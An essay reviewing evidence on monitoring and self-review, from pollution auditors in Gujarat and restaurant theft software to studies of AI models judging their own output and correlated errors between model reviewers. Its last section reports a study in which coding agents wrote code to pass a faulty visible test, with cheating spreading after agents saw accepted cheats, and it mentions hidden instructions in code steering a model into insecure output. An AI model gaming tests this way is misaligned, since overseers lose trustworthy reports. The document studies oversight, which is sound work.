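Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. So the new system did not work only by attracting more honest firms. These firms' honesty depended at least partly on who had hired them and who might repeat their measurements.

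It is harder to say which part of the reform mattered. Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The first three parts must have had some effect as a group, because auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before they were paid for accuracy. When those payments began, reported pollution rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. That suggests the payments helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

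The repeat measurements may also have had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had their readings checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

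Repeat measurements might not work well alone either, because if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The experiment didn't test this argument about incentives, but research on credit ratings offers some support for it. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

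About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the result, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Water pollution fell, but any change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

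The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. When the regulator took action over a reading above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

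The Gujarat results are relevant to AI developers that choose and pay their own outside assessors. Pollution is easier to recheck than an AI model's behaviour, though, because a second technician can sample the same pipe by the same method, whereas assessors may reasonably disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. Assessors also need time to learn a complicated system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning takes a lot of time. On a smaller scale, a client could choose the engineer who reviews an AI operator's logs, pay that engineer a fixed fee, and have a second engineer repeat a fifth of the review.

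### Which employees responded in a call centre

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) studied telephone fundraisers who could invent pledges to make their results look better. The company checked some of the pledges by phoning the donors back, and the researchers varied how much monitoring the callers faced. Some callers cheated more when monitoring fell, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, a substantial number did not.

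The researchers also collected 156 responses to a survey that asked callers whether, for example, the company cared about them. Callers with below-median attitudes to their employer logged 79% more bad calls than the others. Because attitudes were not randomly assigned, it is unclear whether poor treatment leads people to cheat or people who cheat find reasons to resent their employer.

Olken cites the same experiment as evidence that monitoring has diminishing returns. He suggests that an audit rate of 50% or even 25% might have achieved most of the benefit in the Indonesian villages at a much lower cost, though he tested only 4% and 100%. For a company whose engineers each run their own AI agents, this is a reason to start with occasional checks on every engineer and add constant checks only after that. The occasional checks should cover everyone because the company can't tell in advance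 which engineers would behave well unchecked.

### Theft-detection software in restaurants

Software can check every transaction instead of a sample. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains that installed a product called Restaurant Guard. Waiters could steal by taking a customer's cash and cancelling the sale, or by moving a drink that one customer had paid for onto another's bill. The software searched the sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the employees responsible. It flagged only thefts too obvious to explain away, which averaged $108 a week per restaurant.

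After installation, detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Employees with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others, but most of the improvement came from people who stayed and changed their behaviour. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and average tips rose slightly.

The installation order depended on the vendor's schedule and the location of its team, so it was not random. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restaurant after installation with the change over the same weeks in restaurants that were still waiting. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is plausible because the order did not depend on how much theft each restaurant had. A random order would have made the assumption much safer and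 protected against the possibility that the vendor reached some restaurants just as their sales were about to rise.

Even with random timing, the study couldn't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes that came with it. For example, a manager who receives a new weekly report may also start watching the staff more closely. The revenue increase was more than 100 times the fall in detected theft, which makes this a serious possibility. Other possible explanations are that the software stopped a great deal of theft it never flagged, or that waiters put more effort into selling and earning tips once stealing became riskier. In the final version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also considered fairness and a general sense of being watched.

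The measured drop in theft could also be misleading, because waiters who learned what triggered an alert could have switched to other ways of stealing. The higher revenue suggests that such switching does not explain the entire drop.

The reports about a waiter went to a manager. An AI operator working alone would be the only reader of similar reports on the operator's own conduct, so they probably wouldn't have the same deterrent effect.

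### When misconduct moves elsewhere

Monitoring one kind of misconduct can encourage another. The Indonesian auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Overall, only 30% of households had such work. Officials may have hired their relatives to make up for the money they could no longer steal, or because they trusted their relatives to do a good job. Olken finds the first explanation somewhat more likely, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

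*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only their mistakes. The students' work improved only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but their punctuality got substantially worse regardless of the penalties. About 10% stole, and monitoring their mistakes didn't change that. A company that checks an AI operator's payments every week may find that the payments improve while the operator becomes careless about customer data.

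Misconduct doesn't always shift in this way. Pierce and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Duflo and others in which monitoring teachers' attendance did not lead them to neglect other parts of their job. In the restaurants, waiters may even have redirected their effort from stealing to serving customers, since they could replace the lost income with tips.

Pay can also encourage misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* analyses more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers. Paying workers based on their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity but led to considerable cheating and sabotage. The Gujarat accuracy payments also depended on an auditor's rank, but independent technicians produced the scores, and auditors would have struggled to spoil a competitor's readings at another plant. An AI company that ranked its reviewers by the number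 of faults they reported would have neither independent scoring nor a similar barrier to sabotage.

These experiments provide little evidence about what happens after the first year or two. The restaurant effect was still growing in the third month. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink if technicians began to collude with auditors. The Indonesian villages dealt with auditors on only one project, and Olken suggests that repeated visits could make bribery easier, which would be a reason to rotate auditors often.

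### Information that the monitored person does not control

The successful checks mostly compared a person's account of their own work with information from another source. Technicians in Gujarat took new samples, and the call centre asked the donors. The Indonesian auditors inspected the road as well as the team's receipts. The restaurant check is a partial exception because the waiters entered many of the sales records themselves, but they apparently couldn't remove the traces of a cancelled sale.

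The pattern of theft in Indonesia also fits this explanation. Village teams reported prices close to what suppliers charged, and anyone could check those prices by asking a supplier. Nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities, and checking how much rock was in a road required digging it up.

Olken's comment forms come closest to a direct test. In some villages, selected at random, schoolchildren took the forms home, while in others, neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed them out. Missing spending on the road fell by 5 to 9 points when the forms went through schools but did not fall when they went through neighbourhood heads. The heads' forms also came back with more favourable answers, probably because the heads gave them to people who supported the project. The forms reduced missing spending only when the people they might embarrass didn't choose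 who received them. However, Olken found no such difference for invitations without forms, so the evidence is limited.

An AI operator who picks which customers to survey about an agent has the same power as the neighbourhood heads. Software could instead pick the customers at random and send their answers to both the operator and its client.

Independent information isn't always enough to change behaviour. Many callers behaved the same whether or not the company was likely to check their pledges, and the villagers' suspicions about materials didn't stop anyone from stealing them. The students who identified coins made fewer mistakes only when mistakes were expensive. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest in the first year even though the new system set no penalty for inaccuracy. However, they could already lose their licences, and they may have expected the regulator to use the technicians'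 findings.

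## Studies of reviewers: how well people check their own work

Records from an independent source help only if someone reads them well, and in a small team the reader is often the person who did the work. People miss problems in their own work partly because familiarity makes them see what they meant to write instead of what they wrote, and partly because they judge it more kindly when they want it to pass. A remedy for familiarity, such as a month away from the project, may not change how much they want it to pass.

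Experiments have found both problems, and motive seems harder to overcome. People who could earn a bonus for an accurate private opinion still favoured the side they had worked for, and didn't realise how much. Expecting to justify a judgement to someone else sometimes makes people more self-critical, but it can also make them defensive. Adding a second person may not help either. In one hospital, a second nurse's check had no clear benefit when the first nurse had already shared information that could influence it.

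### Proofreading one's own essay

In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (1993), Daneman and Stainton had people write an essay about student life for 30 minutes and proofread it 20 minutes later. The errors included "The best part of student like is socializing", where "like" should be "life". Participants found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other people.

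Participants who had read an error-free version of another person's essay found more errors in it than in an unfamiliar one. Knowing what a text should say seems to make mistakes easier to notice, at least in someone else's writing. Daneman and Stainton then repeated the experiment with a gap of two weeks instead of 20 minutes. They concluded that people are worse at proofreading their own writing probably because they know it extremely well, rather than because of anything special about having written it. If so, reviewers can reduce the problem by waiting until they remember the text less well.

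Reading an AI agent's log is more like proofreading someone else's essay, because the agent wrote the replies. Operators will probably be worst at finding mistakes in the instructions they wrote for the agent. Because seeing an error-free version helps proofreaders, it may also help to reread the company's published refund terms before checking a month of refunds.

Proofreading is only a rough guide to reviewing software or accounts. Anyone who looks closely at a wrong word in a text can tell that it is wrong, but a programmer who misunderstood what a customer wanted won't find the fault by looking harder, and neither will an accountant who misread a contract. An independent reviewer may not share the misunderstanding, so their advantage over the author could be larger in software and accounting than in proofreading.

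### Auditors working for different clients

The essay writers had little to lose by finding a mistake. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied motive in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases that American accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they worked for an outsider considering investing in the company.

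Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. This is a modest effect of about 0.37 standard deviations. The study had answers from only 130 auditors (nine withdrew theirs), so the true difference could be from about 1 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers' finding of any difference is surprising, because the cases were hypothetical, the auditors didn't have to defend their answers, and they gained nothing by approving the accounts. The auditors also had reason to be on guard. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. More experienced auditors gave much the same answers as less experienced ones.

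### Why asking for an honest opinion did not help

Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether people could set such a bias aside when it paid to do so. Each involved 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their own side on the company's value. They then gave the researchers a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents whose private valuations came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

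In the first of these experiments, the researchers varied how they paid the agents. In the other, they paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The table gives the average private valuations. The last column adds the amount the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations to the amount the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs.

| What the researchers varied | Sellers' agents | Buyers' agents | Difference | Difference the agents acknowledged |
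|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $7.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Relationship with the client | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $5.2 million | $1.8 million |

Each of these differences is more than one standard deviation, much larger than the effect on the auditors. The agents seem to have believed much of their exaggeration, rather than merely exaggerating for their clients' benefit, because they didn't drop it once accuracy paid better. They knew their role had influenced them, but acknowledged only about an eighth of the difference in one experiment and a third in the other, so they couldn't correct for the rest.

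The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the experiment on relationships, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be weak evidence that the review is sound.

Neither pay nor familiarity with the client clearly explained the bias. Agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. Agents who spent a few minutes getting to know their clients erred in the client's favour by an average of $3.5 million, compared with $1.4 million for agents who never met them, but the difference could be due to chance. Each experiment had only 56 agents, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

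The experiments don't fully separate wanting a client to win from having already argued the client's case, because every agent gave public advice before the private valuation. Moore and colleagues suggest that the arguments people have made for one side come to mind more easily afterwards. The agents saw the client's own valuation before giving theirs, which may have influenced them, but the difference between the two sides remained after the researchers allowed for this. A bonus larger than $3 might have made people try harder, though extra effort is of limited use against a bias they can't see.

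When a company asks for a frank assessment of an AI agent's safety, an engineer who has spent weeks persuading colleagues to launch it can answer sincerely and still be wrong. This is a good reason for professional bans on self-review to cover honest people too. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) likewise argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

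Unconscious bias also limits what punishment can achieve. Some of the pollution auditors in Gujarat had probably reported readings they never took, and they could stop once somebody began to check. The E-Settle agents were not knowingly misreporting, so they had no similar practice to stop.

### Delay, criteria, checklists and the opposite case

The two-week gap in the proofreading study is the best argument for delaying a review, but it only addresses familiarity with the text. A wait that long is also impractical for an operator whose agent issues refunds all day, though it could suit a quarterly review of the agent's instructions. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) recommends reading a draft aloud, which requires no delay, and cites an experiment in support. This may help reviewers catch writing slips, but not mistaken beliefs, which sound just as reasonable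 aloud.

Another possible remedy is for reviewers to reach their own answer before looking at the one under review. Moore and colleagues tested this with the auditors. Half worked out their own answer on the accounting before deciding whether to accept the company's version, and half did so afterwards. The order made no detectable difference. The auditors already knew whom they were working for when they reached their own answers, so those answers could have been biased too.

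Writing criteria in advance makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. Criteria probably help less when they leave more room for interpretation. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked students to grade their own essays on the same five dimensions, including clarity of thinking and logic of arguments. Students who believed their grades were anonymous graded themselves more generously than students who expected to defend their grades. A rule such as "No refunds after day 30" leaves less room for interpretation than "clarity of thinking", and an operator could write it before launch, along with the number of violations that would stop the agent.

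A checklist helps only if the reviewer works through it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff prepared a drug in a room where researchers had planted errors. The double-check had seven items, and the median participant performed one of them. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. Software could keep a review open until the operator attaches evidence for each item, such as the bank record for a refund. That would make items harder to skip, but the operator could still misread the evidence.

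Moore and colleagues' explanation of the bias suggests a remedy, which is to argue the opposite case. If arguments for launching an agent come to mind too easily, writing down the best reasons not to launch it should restore some balance. They note that people don't consider the opposing view as naturally as their own, so a reviewer would need to do this deliberately. They didn't test the remedy, and it depends on what the reviewer knows. An operator who wrongly believes that the refund limit is 60 days has no reason to list late refunds among the arguments against launch.

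### Expecting to justify the judgement

Accountability, as psychologists use the word, is the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to someone else. It is a promising remedy for a lone operator because the other person does not have to review everything.

Sedikides and colleagues had 77 students write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade their own work. Before grading, some learned that they would have to defend every grade to a graduate student who had won awards for writing and teaching. The others learned that nobody could trace their grades to them. On a scale from 1 (F) to 9 (A), the accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31 and the anonymous students 6.82. A difference this large, about 0.45 standard deviations, would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

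The comparison shows that accountable students graded their essays more harshly, but not that their grades were more accurate or that they found more of the faults. Some may have wanted to avoid seeming conceited. In later experiments, Sedikides and colleagues traced the effect to students being identifiable, which made them expect evaluation and therefore focus on their weaknesses. That focus is closer to what a good self-review needs than modesty is.

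Accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes increases it and sometimes does neither, according to Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), as cited by Sedikides and colleagues. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers describe studies in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their view and judged probabilities better. In other studies, accountable people became defensive, put more into failing projects because of what they had already spent, or paid attention to irrelevant information.

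Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people respect the audience they answer to, do not know its views, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

The last condition is a problem for self-review, since the reviewer has usually built the system and may have promised that it works. The students in the Mars experiment became more critical even though they heard about the interview after finishing their essays, but they had not yet defended the essays to anyone. It is probably best for an operator to arrange the questioning before launch, because someone who is first questioned after an agent has caused trouble may defend the agent more skilfully instead of reviewing it more carefully.

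People tend to adopt the views of those they answer to. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff at several advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise what their main constituencies will accept over what is most accurate. An engineer who has to justify a safety review to a manager with a launch date knows which answer the manager would like, so an outside engineer with no known preference would be a better audience.

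What people have to justify also matters. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, compared people who had to explain how they reached their judgements with people who answered for the results. Explaining the process led to better judgements on relatively simple tasks, but not on complex ones. Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit from explaining the process.

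Some evidence comes from professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment that gave regulators and students conflicting and incomplete information. The experiment found that accountability can improve regulators' recall and keep them from giving too much weight to what they read last. Likewise, an operator who expects questions about an agent's log may read it more thoroughly.

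Tetlock and Mellers warn that people accountable only for their process may put their effort into looking rigorous, while people accountable only for results may manipulate the score, for instance by making easier predictions. An operator could be accountable for both by explaining how the review worked and having someone compare its conclusions with later customer complaints.

### When the second checker knows what to expect

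Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The second nurse often isn't independent of the first, so the check doesn't always separate their duties. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

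Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked independently for only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as stating the dose before the colleague had worked it out. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without. The true figure could be anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher, so double-checking may have been useful, made no difference or even done some harm. This result applies mostly to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to judge. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

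When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nurses may check more carefully when they think a check is necessary. But the nurses who asked for a second check may also have been the more careful ones, in which case the check itself might explain little of the difference.

Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Most studies that compared double with single checking did not define or examine how often the checks were independent.

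A simple calculation shows how much independence could matter. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of every 100 faults. If they work independently and all faults are equally hard to spot, both will miss about 4. If the second reviewer hears the first one's conclusion and then catches only 5 of the 20 faults the first one missed, both will miss 15.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why double-checks fail. Nurses skip them when they are interrupted, have heavy workloads or can't find a free colleague. When two nurses do check, each may rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Researchers often measure compliance by whether someone recorded a second check, which doesn't show whether the second nurse worked anything out. Reminders, training and barcode-based audits increased compliance in a few studies,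 but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent.

An operator can prime a colleague just as easily by sending an agent's log with a note that the odd-looking refunds are a known issue. It would be better to send the log and the refund policy without comment, and to have the colleague write down any faults before the two discuss the log. The auditors were still biased towards their client when they reached an answer first, but a colleague with no stake in the agent is less biased to begin with.

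### Errors that self-review catches and misses

Self-review should work best when an error conflicts with a clear rule or a separate record. An operator who sees that a refund exceeds a fixed limit, or that the log and the bank statement show different totals, can't easily explain it away. But the operator still has to think to check. In the hospital simulation, 95% of participants drew up the correct volume of the drug, which was part of their immediate task. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy, which required them to connect the task with other information in the records.

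People who review their own work tend to miss errors that follow from their mistaken beliefs, such as a wrong idea of the refund limit, and to be lenient when the evidence is ambiguous. Neither problem averages out over many reviews, because the operator brings the same beliefs and hopes for the agent to each one.

People with a motive to approve still reject some work. The auditors who imagined working for the company rejected its accounting 71% of the time, though the researchers had deliberately chosen aggressive accounting. Operators who report a fault in their own agent are usually acting against their own interest, so their reports deserve to be taken seriously. A clean result is weaker evidence, so an outsider with only a few hours would do better to recheck a sample of what the operator passed than to review faults the operator has already admitted.

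## Tests of AI systems: models reviewing their own output, people reviewing work they ordered

Even a few hours of an outsider's time costs money. It is cheaper for a lone operator to have an AI model review what the agent did, or to read it personally. Reading it personally may feel like an independent review because the agent did the work.

Researchers have tested AI reviewers much more thoroughly than people who review work they ordered. AI reviewers catch real faults, including some in their own output, but they tend to rate that output too favourably. A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. At one software company where developers doubled their output with AI, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

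### Self-preference and real differences in quality

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. Much of the research on it follows Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models judging news summaries favoured their own, and that this preference was correlated with their ability to recognise them. But a model may prefer its own summaries because they are better.

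One way to distinguish self-preference from a deserved high score is to get a separate judgement of the answer's quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a "gold" judgement of that answer, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead kept the answer the same and changed the judge. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. If a model ranked its own answer second and the other seven judges put it fourth on average, its bias on that question was two places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured themselves, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4%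 of its competitors' answers, but the panel also ranked it best, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce the bias, which averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 on the same questions with names shown. The measure probably overstates the bias by about 0.15 places, because every other judge also moves its own answer up and pushes the rest down. It also compares models only with one another, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' verdicts on the answers.

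A model might also favour its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, self-preference couldn't be the reason. In reruns of four earlier studies, the judge's inability to identify the right answer accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

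The original result on news summaries disappeared. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, by about 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on another. However, GPT-5 rather than people decided which summaries were inferior. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially among larger models. On multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

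Roytburg and colleagues tested older models than Ansari and colleagues did, and nobody appears to have applied their control to the newest models. A reviewer may pass a fault because it favors its own output or because it can't solve the problem, and the remedy depends on the cause. Another model of similar ability could correct for self-preference. If the reviewer can't solve the problem, the operator needs a more capable model or a separate record to check against.

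### A fresh conversation

Opening a new conversation before asking for a review is the easiest change an operator can make. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as software fixes and emails. Each action appeared either earlier in the same conversation as the model's own work or in a new conversation.

When the model rated software fixes in a new conversation, it would rate a working fix above a failed one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated a fix later in the conversation where it wrote it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. In another test, hidden instructions in the code led the model to write something insecure. The model was five times as likely to approve the result when it reviewed it in the conversation where it wrote the code.

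Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself, and giving it more time to reason didn't help much either. The effect was also much weaker when the researchers inserted someone else's work into the conversation as if it were the model's own. A developer who tests a reviewer only on stock examples may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own work.

There is weaker evidence that a fresh conversation helps a model find faults it has to search for. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that it did, but the same researcher later found problems with the data. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Without that set, fresh reviews scored 28.6% and same-conversation reviews 27.1% on a measure that combines how many faults a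 reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct. The difference could easily be due to chance. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

A fresh conversation therefore seems to make a model less lenient towards a fault it can recognise, without giving it any new knowledge.

### A different model

Using a different model as the reviewer can add knowledge, but the new reviewer may also be worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

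| Who wrote the program | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes, so review by the same model has some value. Claude did better, fixing 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and breaking five that worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. An operator could avoid most of that damage by having the reviewer report faults instead of rewriting the work.

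The best result with a reviewer from another company was also no better than having Claude write the program alone, which cost about half as much ($0.23 versus $0.44 per problem). Much of the benefit of using a different model in this experiment may have come from using a better one.

Song's experiment has the same difficulty. Song planted 150 faults in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably produced. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of them, and one review by Opus 4.6 plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

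### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is useful only for faults that the first one misses. Suppose each of two models misses a share *p* of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each model misses 10 faults in every 100, the results are as follows.

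| Correlation | Faults both models miss | Faults only the second model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.21 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models picked the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The correlations might differ when models read an agent's log, but a correlation of 0.56 would mean that a second model finds fewer than half of the faults one might expect it to find.

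Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For *n* judges, the number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, the three leading models provide about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges. The models were 92% accurate on average, and a majority vote among them raised accuracy only to 93.3%. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, because their errors were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

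Weaker models shared fewer errors with the leading ones. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models raised that to 3.8, but the larger panel was less accurate than the best three models alone. An operator therefore shouldn't choose a reviewer just because it makes different mistakes, since it may also make more of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Song cites a rate of about 60% on one set of benchmarks. If each question had three wrong options, two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored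 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions.

Two runs of the same model make more similar errors than two different models do. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two runs of the same model and 0.59 for two different models. A human colleague may be more independent than a second run or a different model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though the human figures come from different questions.

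Shared errors may also lead models to favour each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places too high, though this figure includes each judge's own answers. A reviewer from another family is a sensible precaution, but its approval isn't a second independent opinion.

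### Fixed tests and mechanical checks

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions that a program could settle, such as whether a text contained commas or whether some code would pass a particular test. GPT-5 was right about the code 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss the failure if it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had written it.

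That ratio probably exaggerates the bias, since a strong model tends to fail only the hardest tests, where anyone would struggle to see the fault. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they allowed for difficulty. Self-preference was much smaller on the instruction-following questions, such as the one about commas, and for most models it could have been due to chance. A vote among five models from different families reduced the bias on those questions but didn't remove it.

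An operator can avoid the bias by running the test instead of asking a model to predict the result. A mechanical check is a program that compares the agent's work with a rule or a separate record, for instance by counting the days between purchase and refund. It gives the same answer whoever did the work, and it can cover every refund instead of a sample. It can't judge whether a reply was tactful or a medical answer complete. When models graded a set of medical conversations against written criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication were among the most susceptible.

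A fixed test is a case whose correct result someone has written down in advance. Like other preset criteria, it is hard to relax later. But an operator who is wrong about the refund limit will put the same mistake into the test, so the expected answer should come from the company's published terms or a colleague. An agent that can see the test may also pass it without doing the job.

### How cheating spreads among agents

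In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied that second weakness in teams of agents that could see each other's work. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

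When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The pattern held for every OpenAI model and both small open models in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

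Another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, which suggests that same-model review can work when the violation is obvious from the code. Rejection kept the other cheats out of the product, but they stayed in the shared record, where other agents could learn the method. Of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat, 34% cheated themselves.

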